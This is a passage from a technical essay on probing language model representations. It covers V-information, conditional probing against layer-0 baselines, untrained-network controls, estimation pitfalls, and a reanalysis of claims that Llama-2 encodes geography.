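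Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory, and they don't claim that any one family is right. Hewitt finds small families more interesting because it is more surprising for a complex property to have a simple relation to the vectors.

### V-information and mutual information

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. The earlier example of an encrypted document shows how far apart they can be for realistic families. Let $X$ be an encrypted message, $t(X)$ its decrypted text and $Y$ its topic, and suppose there are four equally likely topics that the text always makes clear. An observer with unlimited computing power can get 2 bits about the topic from either version. But if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only ordinary text classifiers, then

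$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

Decrypting the message has created usable information. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies to observers without such limits. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, makes the same point about features in general.

V-information can also differ between representations that have the same mutual information with a property. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a function that gives every sentence its own arbitrary integer. As long as BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, these integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors for the whole sentence. But a linear probe could not use the integers to predict anything about a new sentence.

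V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information that depends on the sample size and the complexity of the family of predictors. For linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples.

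### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and colleagues tested five properties: coarse part-of-speech tags, finer English tags, dependency labels (the grammatical relation between a word and the word it attaches to), named entities and sentiment. Their probes were affine, meaning linear with an added constant. For sentiment, the probes used the average of the word vectors in a sentence. The baseline was always layer 0.

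The table gives the results for ELMo's two contextual layers in bits.

| Property | Baselined: layer 1 | Baselined: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

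Probes predict part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that this was because word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but they left the question open. Conditional probing tests this by giving the probe the input embedding along with each layer. The gap for coarse tags then shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so the loss of word information seems to explain about half of the difference, although the published figures are too rounded to give an exact share. It explains less of the difference for dependency labels, where the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

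The first layer still scores higher than the second for part of speech. Conditional probing therefore gives the same ranking as description length, whereas selectivity ranked the second layer higher.

In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than the corresponding baselined score, because the amount a layer has lost can't be negative. The first layer's scores for sentiment break this rule slightly, with a conditional score of 0.17 and a baselined score of 0.18. Differences of 0.01 bits can therefore come from rounding or estimation error, at least for sentiment, which has only one label per sentence.

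### Results on RoBERTa

RoBERTa-base is much deeper than ELMo, so it shows the effect of depth more clearly. The table gives its results for coarse part of speech by layer. The last three columns, calculated from the published V-entropies, split each baselined score into what the layer adds to layer 0 and what it has lost.

| Layer | Accuracy: layer alone | Accuracy: with layer 0 | Added (conditional), bits | Lost, bits | Baselined, bits |
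|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 97.4% | 97.7% | 0.227 | 0.021 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 97.3% | 97.7% | 0.225 | 0.028 | 0.197 |
| 12 | 96.9% | 97.5% | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.174 |

The baselined score falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12, but what the layers add to layer 0 hardly changes. Nearly all of the fall comes from information that was already accessible in the input embeddings but that a linear probe reads less well from the later layers.

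The next table compares the best layer for each property and measure with layer 12, again in bits and calculated from the same results.

| Property | Baselined: best layer | Baselined: layer 12 | Conditional: best layer | Conditional: layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.218 | 0.174 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.213 | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Dependency labels | 0.839 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
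| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.177 | 0.056 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

For dependency labels, conditioning on layer 0 only reduces the fall from 0.119 to 0.089 bits. For named entities and sentiment, the pattern across layers is almost the same with either measure. The value for sentiment drops steeply after layer 7 even when the probe also has the input embeddings, so the later layers must have made some information that earlier layers extracted from context less accessible.

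### Reading accuracy curves across depth

Many probing studies plot accuracy against depth and find a curve that rises and then falls. For part of speech in RoBERTa, accuracy falls mostly because the information that the word itself gives about the answer becomes less accessible, so the fall doesn't show that later layers discard grammar worked out in the middle layers. The error rate of a probe on a single layer grows from 2.4% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 12. When the probe also receives layer 0, the error rate grows only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

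The original curve still correctly describes each layer alone. For a tagger that reads only one layer, layer 4 is a better choice than layer 12. But the curve's fall is not evidence about what the network does with context.

The conditional curve may be flat because layers 5 to 11 just preserve what layer 4 had already made accessible. Testing this requires comparing each layer with the previous one.

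### Pimentel and colleagues' control functions

Pimentel and colleagues had already described a conditional measure in 2020, but based it on mutual information. They start with a contextual vector $R$ and apply a control function $c$, which removes some of its information. Their control functions identify the word from $R$ and replace the vector with a fixed embedding of that word, so everything about the context disappears. They call the difference in information about the tag $T$ the gain:

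$$I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = I(T;R \mid c(R)).$$

The subtraction on the left equals the conditional quantity on the right because $c(R)$ is computed from $R$, so an ideal observer who has $R$ can learn nothing more from $c(R)$. The layer therefore loses none of the information in $c(R)$, and the whole difference is information that the layer adds.

In practice, the estimated gain can differ from the theoretical one. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues estimate the gain by training one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$, which is baselined probing. Real probes can't always recover from $R$ what the word embedding gives them directly. In the example with two tags, suppose the layer's vectors for unambiguous words differ very slightly from word to word. An ideal observer could use these differences to identify every word, so the true gain would be 0.1 bits. A linear probe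 with limited data might be unable to use them, in which case subtraction would still give −0.8 bits.

Something like this may have happened in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments. They probed multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using deep MLP probes and choosing the best of 50 for each estimate. One baseline used fastText vectors, and the other, called one-hot, learned a vector for each word during probe training. For four of the languages, the table shows how many bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with each input.

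| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Negative gains are impossible in theory, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of training good enough probes on finite data. FastText also left far less uncertainty about the tag than one-hot in all four languages, even though a fastText vector is determined by the word and so can't contain more information about the tag than the word does. The scores evidently reflect how easily the probes could use each input, as well as how much information it contained.

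The Turkish result doesn't show whether BERT adds anything to fastText. BERT's vectors may contain useful context but make word endings harder to read, while fastText, which builds its vectors from pieces of words, represents these endings well. A probe given both vectors would help to show whether BERT's contain useful information that fastText's lack.

For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the initial uncertainty. In five languages, the gain was under 5%. These small gains are ambiguous in the same way, because a loss of word information could be offsetting part of what BERT adds.

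### Which quantity should a probe estimate?

Pimentel and colleagues' case for mutual information rests on a simple relation. A probe's cross-entropy is the true uncertainty plus an error term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones:

$$H_{\text{probe}}(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{error}, \qquad \text{error} \ge 0.$$

The most accurate probe, in this sense, always gives the closest estimate, so researchers don't need to choose a probe family or defend one. They also object to favouring probes that are bad at memorising, since learning words is part of knowing a language. They doubt that counting layers measures a probe's simplicity, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is large enough.

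If the aim is to find out what a linear probe can use, Hewitt and colleagues would count only the difference between the trained probe and the best linear probe as error. The rest of the extra uncertainty, which is the difference between the best linear probe and an ideal observer, is part of the answer. However, a result for linear probes may not hold for other kinds of probe.

Mutual information is the right measure for finding out how much context matters for tagging Turkish words, with BERT just a tool for estimating it, while V-information is the right one for finding out what a layer of BERT has made easier to extract. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues name the theory of Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt to define ease of extraction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats information content and ease of extraction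 as separate things to measure.

Joining the vectors would be useful on either view. An ideal observer gets the same information from $R$ as from $[c(R);R]$, so a powerful probe on the joined vector estimates the gain that Pimentel and colleagues define. The probe also doesn't have to learn to recover the word from $R$, which should make negative gains less common.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that control functions and control tasks are equivalent if the control is random. That result is about choosing between probes, so it doesn't justify replacing layer 0 with a control task when measuring what a layer adds.

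### Extensions and recent uses

Hewitt and colleagues suggest combining conditional probing with description length by applying description length to the joined vectors. V-information measures how well the best probe in a family can do, but not how many examples it takes to find that probe. The difference in code length between $[B;0]$ and $[B;R]$ would measure how much a layer helps a probe that also has the baseline, including when the probe is trained on few labels.

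An average score can also hide where the added information is. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of V-information for single examples. The conditional equivalent would be

$$\log_2 p_{B,R}(y) - \log_2 p_B(y),$$

where the two terms are the log-probabilities that the two probes give to the correct label. In the example with two tags, this is 1 bit for each ambiguous token and zero for every other token, with an average of 0.1. Individual values can be negative even when the average is positive. Sorting real tokens by this score would show whether a layer helps with ambiguous words or with something else, such as rare words.

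*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses conditional V-information to compare any two representations. It counts them as functionally similar for a task if neither adds anything to the other, so that conditional V-information is zero in both directions. The two directions correspond to the "added" and "lost" columns for RoBERTa. The paper relates them to model stitching, in which researchers train a small map from one network's vectors to another's and let the second network's remaining layers finish the task. Any increase in cross-entropy measures what the first network's vectors lack, for the predictors that the map and the remaining layers can form. The test has to run in both directions because one representation may contain everything the other does and more.

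Garg applied conditional probing to small transformers that do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Each model receives the studies' results and their sampling variances, which measure how much each result could vary by chance. To weight the studies correctly, the model must also estimate how much the true effect differs between them. Garg probed for the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on these weights, and used the sampling variances as the baseline. Adding the model's last layer to the baseline raised a linear probe's $R^2$ by 0.58 on data like the training data, but by only 0.31 on data in which chance variation dominated.

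The new data contain less information about the differences between studies, so the fall doesn't show that the layer represents the data only about half as well. Garg estimated the maximum improvement over the baseline with a linear probe on features of the full input, and got 0.62 on the first dataset and 0.33 on the second. The layer achieved about 95% of that maximum on both. Comparisons between datasets require dividing each score by this maximum. Comparisons between layers on the same data don't, because dividing every layer's score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

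## What a conditional probing score does not show

A conditional score measures what a layer adds to a baseline for one kind of probe. The score can be high for an untrained layer, and it can be zero even when the baseline and the layer together determine the label. Both cases are easy to construct with the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

### A positive score without training

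Suppose the baseline holds two independent bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive-or. A linear probe on the baseline computes a score $s(b_1,b_2)=w_1b_1+w_2b_2+c$, and higher scores mean a higher probability of label 1. Whatever the weights,

$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=s(0,0)+s(1,1).$$

The left side sums the scores of the two combinations with label 1, and the right side sums those with label 0. The probe therefore can't give the combinations with label 1 higher scores on average. Under cross-entropy, a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident correct answer lowers it, so this probe does best by giving both labels a probability of one half every time. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, and the baseline has no V-information about the label.

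Now add a layer with a single random ReLU unit, which replaces negative results with zero:

$$f=\max(0,\;0.8b_1-0.5b_2).$$

As with Leung's negation labels, one random feature is enough to make the label linearly separable. The score $4f-2.2b_1+b_2$ equals the label for all four combinations of bits, and larger probe weights bring the remaining uncertainty arbitrarily close to zero. The layer's conditional V-information is therefore 1 bit, the maximum, even though the layer's weights are random. Any unit whose two weights have opposite signs would work. If the signs are random, a layer of ten units has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one such unit.

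In *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved that if two bounded sets of points are some minimum distance apart, a wide enough random ReLU layer makes them linearly separable with high probability. But the margin the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of points, so a probe with limited data might not find the separation.

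The effect also appears in experiments. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) trained small networks on artificial two-class data and probed the hidden layers before training and after every pass through the data. The probes scored 100% each time.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a similar test with numerical properties. They used a fixed random function to turn two hidden numbers into 256 inputs, passed these through a small network, and used a linear probe to recover the two numbers. With about 100 hidden units, the probe's $R^2$ was already close to 1 on the untrained network, as high as on the trained one. The networks differed when the two numbers were used to predict the hidden vectors instead. With 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's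 vectors, compared with 78% or 99% after training, depending on how strongly the training penalised large weights. This reverse measure shows how much of the representation a property accounts for, not how accessible the property is.

*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an exception, two classes made of endless parallel strips that a random ReLU network of any fixed size fails to separate with probability one. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length can produce only finitely many vectors, so this exception doesn't apply to it. Experiments are still needed to measure how much a random transformer layer adds for a real property and a realistic amount of data.

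Conditioning on layer 0 removes information in the word itself from a layer's score, but the score can still include gains from mixing information across words that random weights could have produced. An untrained network is therefore still needed as a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues found that RoBERTa's layers add about 0.2 bits about part of speech to layer 0, but they didn't test an untrained network, so their results don't show how much of this comes from training.

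### A zero score that hides information

In the second example, the baseline holds one bit, the layer holds another, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two. The equation above applies again, so a linear probe on the joined vectors still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. The conditional score is therefore zero, even though the two bits together determine the label.

A linear probe could miss what a layer adds about negation. Suppose an adjective's input embedding encodes whether the word is positive or negative, and its vector in a later layer encodes only whether "not" applies to it. The sentiment depends on both, but giving a linear probe the later vector as well as the embedding would not improve its predictions of sentiment.

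An MLP probe can compute an exclusive-or, and it changes the scores in the two examples in opposite directions.

| Label | Conditional score, linear probe | Conditional score, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two baseline bits, with a random layer | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or of a baseline bit and a layer bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first row shows the familiar case, where a stronger probe extracts more from the baseline. In the second row, the MLP can combine the two bits, so a stronger probe can raise a conditional score as well as lower it. A study that reports a conditional score of zero for linear probes should therefore also report the score for a small MLP.

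Pure cases of the second kind may be rare in real networks. In the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that a network computes a feature slightly differently when another feature is present. If the difference is systematic, a linear probe can use it to predict the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two features.

Regularisation can still prevent a probe from finding an exclusive-or that is linearly readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives the weights needed to read a single feature and an exclusive-or from the same small network. The weights for the exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large overall, so a penalty on squared weights is almost six times as large. If a weaker penalty raises the conditional score on held-out data, the original penalty made the score understate what the layer adds.

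### Adding an untrained network

Conditional probing and the untrained network control for different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

Its closest precedent is *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, which tests whether adding an untrained GPT2-XL improves predictions of brain responses made from only a sentence's length and its position in the passage. It did not, and after correction for multiple tests, no single location in the brain showed a significant improvement. Sentence length, position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of the trained network's predictive success, and word senses and sentence structure explained a small additional amount. Earlier researchers had taken the untrained network's success at predicting brain responses as a sign that the transformer architecture itself resembles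 the brain.

Let $B$ be the baseline, $R$ the trained layer and $U$ the same layer of an untrained network. If $B$ is the trained layer 0, $U$ is best taken from a partly randomised network with the same embeddings. There are two ways to combine the methods.

The first is to run conditional probing on both networks with the same baseline and subtract the gains. The baseline term cancels:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)-I_{\mathcal V}(U\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,U)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R).$$

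This estimates how much more useful training made the layer, on balance, to a probe that also has the baseline. It can be negative.

The second is to include the untrained activations in the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B,U)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,U)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,U,R).$$

This estimates what the trained layer offers that the probe can't get from the baseline and the random layer together. In theory it can't be negative.

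Suppose the remaining uncertainty is 0.34 bits with the baseline alone, 0.20 with the untrained layer added, 0.11 with the trained layer added and 0.10 with both. The trained layer's gain over the baseline is 0.23 bits and the untrained layer's is 0.14, so the first version gives 0.09 bits. The second version gives 0.10 bits, because adding the trained layer to the baseline and untrained layer reduces the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10. The difference of 0.01 bits is $I_{\mathcal V}(U\to Y\mid B,R)$, which is what the untrained layer still adds to the baseline and the trained layer.

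That difference can be large. If the trained layer resolved one half of the ambiguous words and the untrained layer resolved the other half, the first version would give zero, but the second would be positive because the trained layer resolves words that the untrained one doesn't. The first version is needed to show that training made a property more accessible, and the second to show that the trained layer has something random mixing lacks.

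Both versions should use several random networks, one at a time. Combining many in one baseline would make the second version too strict, because a linear probe on enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. The trained layer would then add little, regardless of what it had learned.

### How accurate the estimates are

The error bound that Xu and colleagues proved shows how much data an estimate needs. With $n$ examples and probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error is at most

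$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest absolute value a log-probability can take and $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the probe family can fit random noise.

The bound is too loose to use as an error bar. If no probability falls below 0.001, then with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the second term alone is 0.54 bits, more than twice what RoBERTa's layers added for part of speech. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 29 million examples.

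The bound also applies when researchers fit and score probes on the same data. Conditional scores are then too high, because the probe with more inputs always fits at least as well, even if the extra inputs are noise. Researchers normally score probes on held-out data instead, as in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021). Conditional scores on held-out data tend to be too low, because the probe with more inputs has more weights to estimate and so usually falls further short of the best probe in its family.

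### Overfitting the longer input

Under a standard large-sample approximation, each extra weight in a probe trained without regularisation raises the expected held-out cross-entropy by about $1/(2n)$ nats, or $0.72/n$ bits, for $n$ training examples. For a property with two labels, including a RoBERTa-base layer in the probe's input adds 768 weights. This lowers the conditional score by about 0.055 bits with 10,000 examples and about 0.006 bits with 100,000. Properties with more labels need more weights, and therefore more data to keep the effect as small.

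Overfitting shows up as a bigger gap between training and test cross-entropy for the joined probe than for the baseline probe, and as a conditional score that keeps rising with more training data. Accuracy may hardly change. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, V-information on test data was lowest after the tenth and last pass through the data, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Stopping training when validation cross-entropy stops improving limits overfitting.

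A useful check is to add a second half to the probe's input that contains no new information. Hewitt and colleagues joined RoBERTa's layer 0 to a copy of itself, and the cross-entropy changed by at most 0.004 bits on any of their five properties. This shows that training on a longer vector did not itself hurt the probe, but it doesn't test for overfitting, because a copy gives a linear probe no new pattern to fit. A stricter check is to join each word's baseline vector to the layer's vector for another word, chosen at random within the same part of the data. The true gain is then close to zero, and the drop in the held-out score measures how much the extra inputs hurt the probe.

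### Negative scores and small test sets

Even in a good experiment, a probe can score worse with extra inputs, although in theory they never hurt. When Hewitt and colleagues added layer 0 to a sentiment probe on RoBERTa's fourth layer, its cross-entropy rose from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. The increase must come from estimation error.

To check whether a negative score is just noise, a researcher can subtract the two probes' losses on each test example and calculate the standard error of the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, 900 sentences give a standard error of about 0.017 bits, so a score of −0.01 could easily be noise. For word labels, the standard error should be estimated by resampling whole sentences or documents, because words from the same text are not independent. A score far below zero suggests overfitting or a mistake such as pairing vectors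 with the wrong labels.

Replacing negative scores with zero biases averages upwards, even though the true value can't be negative. If the true gain is zero and the standard error is 0.017 bits, the adjusted scores would average about 0.007 bits.

The way researchers split a small dataset can also push scores down. In the forum discussion about exclusive-ors, some probes on LLaMA-2-13B scored well below 50% on tasks with two equally common labels. The probes used vectors of 5,120 numbers and two sets of 1,500 statements, with a fifth held out for testing. Truth was balanced across the whole collection, so if statements mentioning India happened to be mostly true in the training data, those left for testing were mostly false. A probe that learned that accidental pattern would do worse than guessing on the test data. Larger datasets, and repeated splits that keep related statements together,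 make this problem easier to detect and avoid.

### Unequal scales and penalties

Regularisation restricts a probe more where the activations are small, so a probe trained on the baseline and the layer together may make little use of whichever has the smaller activations. If that is the baseline, conditional probing behaves more like baselined probing. If it is the layer, the score will be close to zero.

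The score can also be too high. If the penalty is too strong for the baseline probe, the probe leaves some of the baseline's information unused. If the layer holds the same information in larger values, the joined probe can use it, which raises the score even though the baseline already contained that information.

One way to detect these problems is to multiply $R$ by 10 and repeat the experiment. Without regularisation, the best possible linear probe would score the same, so a large change means the penalty or the training procedure is affecting the result. The remedy is to standardise both halves using only the training data, give each half its own penalty, and tune the baseline probe separately.

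*Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes an easy way to apply separate penalties to the baseline and the activations in linear regression. Dividing each half of the joined vector by the square root of its penalty, then applying an ordinary penalty of 1 to the whole vector, gives the same predictions as two separate penalties. The study tries 18 penalty values for each half, or 324 combinations. Separate penalties matter most when the baseline is very small, such as a single number for sentence length next to thousands of activations.

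### A baseline without the relevant words

If a probe for a whole text's sentiment uses only the vector at the final full stop, that vector is the same for every text at layer 0, which is the last-token error again. Conditioning on it removes nothing, so the conditional score equals the probed layer's ordinary V-information.

A baseline that contributes nothing is easy to detect by comparing its probe with one that receives no input and predicts only how common each label is. If their cross-entropies are equal, the experiment needs a baseline that includes the relevant words, such as pooled embeddings.

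### Accuracy in place of cross-entropy

The exclusive-or examples also show that accuracy can improve when cross-entropy does not. A linear rule can get three of the four combinations right, for example by predicting 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. In the second example, the baseline bit alone allows only 50% accuracy, so the best linear rule on both bits gains 25 points, although the conditional V-information is zero. It is zero because a linear probe confident enough to lower its cross-entropy on three combinations would incur a large loss on the fourth.

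Accuracy and cross-entropy also rank RoBERTa's layers differently for sentiment. With layer 0 included, layers 5 and 6 had the highest accuracy, at 87.5%, compared with 86.9% for layer 7. But layer 7 lowered cross-entropy the most, by 0.188 bits, while layer 5 lowered it by 0.165 and layer 6 by 0.155. If accuracy improves while cross-entropy gets worse, the probe may be overconfident. One way to test this is to rescale the probe's scores on validation data so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. This doesn't change which label it ranks first.

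## Rechecking claims that networks hold maps and game boards

A probe can predict where a place is from a language model's activations on the place's name. Another can predict where the pieces are on a game board from the activations of a network that has processed only a list of moves. Researchers cite both results as evidence that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model of the world. The place-name result is much weaker evidence once the input embeddings are probed too, but comparison with an untrained network weakens the board-game result only slightly.

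### Coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through the Llama-2 models. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the vector at the name's last token. On held-out places, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A small MLP probe raised the larger model's score only to 0.93. The same method predicted when historical figures died, with an $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

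Their comparisons were weak. $R^2$ compares the probe only with always guessing the average location, which scores zero. They put ten random tokens before each name, which lowered the scores, but this tests how sensitive the vectors are to context. They started probing at layer 1 and did not probe the input embeddings or an untrained network. They knew that word vectors encode some geography, and they cited *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, in which small language models predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec's static vectors. They thought that paper's models were too small to show what larger ones learn.

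They did take one rival explanation seriously. Suppose the network has a separate feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. A linear probe can give each feature a weight equal to the average latitude of that country's places in the training data:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\sum_c \bar{y}_c\,\mathbf{1}[x\in c],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x\in c]$ is 1 if place $x$ is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. The probe then puts every town at the centre of its country. The network would hold only a list of countries, and the probe would learn the map from its labels.

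Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that using such a list to predict each place's coordinates from its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both scores are higher than those of any Llama-2 probe. A high $R^2$ on a random split of the data therefore can't show that a network has a map.

To test for a map, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.071 when the training data included the country and 0.164 when they did not. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence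 for a map, since features for larger regions could also produce it. A probe on word vectors might pass the test too, because after training on Spain it could place Portugal nearby if the two countries' place names have similar vectors. The held-out test therefore needs an embedding baseline, just as the original test does.

### Random layers in a small model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the place-name experiment on Pythia-160m, the smallest model that Gurnee and Tegmark had probed. The paper averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a name, which avoids the last-token error. It then compared the trained network with 100 copies that had the trained embeddings but random layers.

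The random layers lowered $R^2$ from about 0.45 at the input embeddings to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained network scored slightly higher at that layer, but the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

A lead this reliable can still be small. If the random copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.003, a lead of 25 standard deviations would be 0.075, just enough for the trained network to match the embeddings. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry in its embeddings, but beating the random copies' 0.38 doesn't establish this. The trained layers would have to beat the embeddings' 0.45, or improve a probe that already receives the embeddings.

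The comparison supports the narrower claim that Pythia-160m's trained layers leave geographic information more accessible than random layers do. Most, and perhaps nearly all, of the accessible geographic information in this model is already in the input embeddings.

### What the layers add in larger models

Pythia-160m is a poor guide to larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark found that scores rose with model size and that the Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models. They suspected this gap was due to the amount of training text, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

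Barenholtz ran the missing embedding baselines on two of these larger models, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places, historical figures and data split. The table gives $R^2$ on held-out items. The two averaged baselines use all the words or tokens in a name. The deeper-layer results use the last token, and the layer reported was chosen on validation data.

| Input to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
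|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-2.8B input embeddings, averaged | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B input embeddings, averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

On places, the input embeddings reach about 72% of the deeper layer's score in Pythia-2.8B and 64% in Llama-2-7B. The two models' embeddings score almost the same, so the difference comes from the layers. Llama-2's layers explain nearly three quarters of the variance that its embeddings do not. Testing only Pythia-160m would have led to a much lower estimate of how much the layers contribute.

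Adding static word vectors to the activations raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01. In conditional probing terms, the deeper layer has lost almost nothing that a linear probe could read from those vectors. Subtracting the word vectors' $R^2$ from the layer's is therefore a fair measure of what the layer adds. Llama-2's selected layer adds about 0.41 to GloVe's $R^2$ for latitude and 0.35 for longitude.

Barenholtz did not test a network with random layers, so the comparison doesn't formally show that training Llama-2's layers produced the gain. But random layers would be unlikely to produce the same gain. A probe trained on the coordinates of some towns can't locate a new one unless trained weights relate its name to theirs. In Pythia-160m, random layers made the prediction worse.

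The last token alone did surprisingly well at layer 0, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. This may be because a final "County" or "station" is already a clue to the location. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", and they noticed that the United Kingdom had far more railway stations in the data than any other country. The last token was less helpful for the year of death, with an $R^2$ of 0.31 at layer 0, compared with 0.52 for the average over the whole name.

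### Countries or coordinates?

Static vectors can predict coordinates because the names of places in the same region occur near similar words. In GloVe, for example, the names of eastern places tend to have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue". Barenholtz argues that the transformers may outperform static vectors by capturing the same kind of pattern better, since most of their advantage consists of assigning places to the right country and people to the right century.

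The evidence for this is strong for overall accuracy. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. This replacement discarded the probe's predictions about positions within countries and corrected its mistakes about the country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, but this was higher than the 0.06 for GloVe.

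But that probe was trained to reduce the total error, which depends mostly on differences between countries. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so Llama-2's activations contain much more information about positions within countries than the original probe used. Removing the structure of static vectors as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so static vectors account for some of this information. The remaining correlations are the best evidence in these experiments that the activations encode location more finely than by country.

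Another baseline used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. Each vector belongs to a single place or person, so Wikipedia2Vec can distinguish places that share a name, which averaged word vectors can't. On the places with such a vector, Wikipedia2Vec scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.77 and 0.81 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. For the year of death, it scored 0.80, between Pythia's 0.74 and Llama-2's 0.82.

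Barenholtz describes this as a match with Pythia on coordinates, but the median error was 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the Wikipedia vectors. $R^2$ is based on squared errors, which give extra weight to the worst misses, so two probes can have the same $R^2$ even if one has half the median error of the other.

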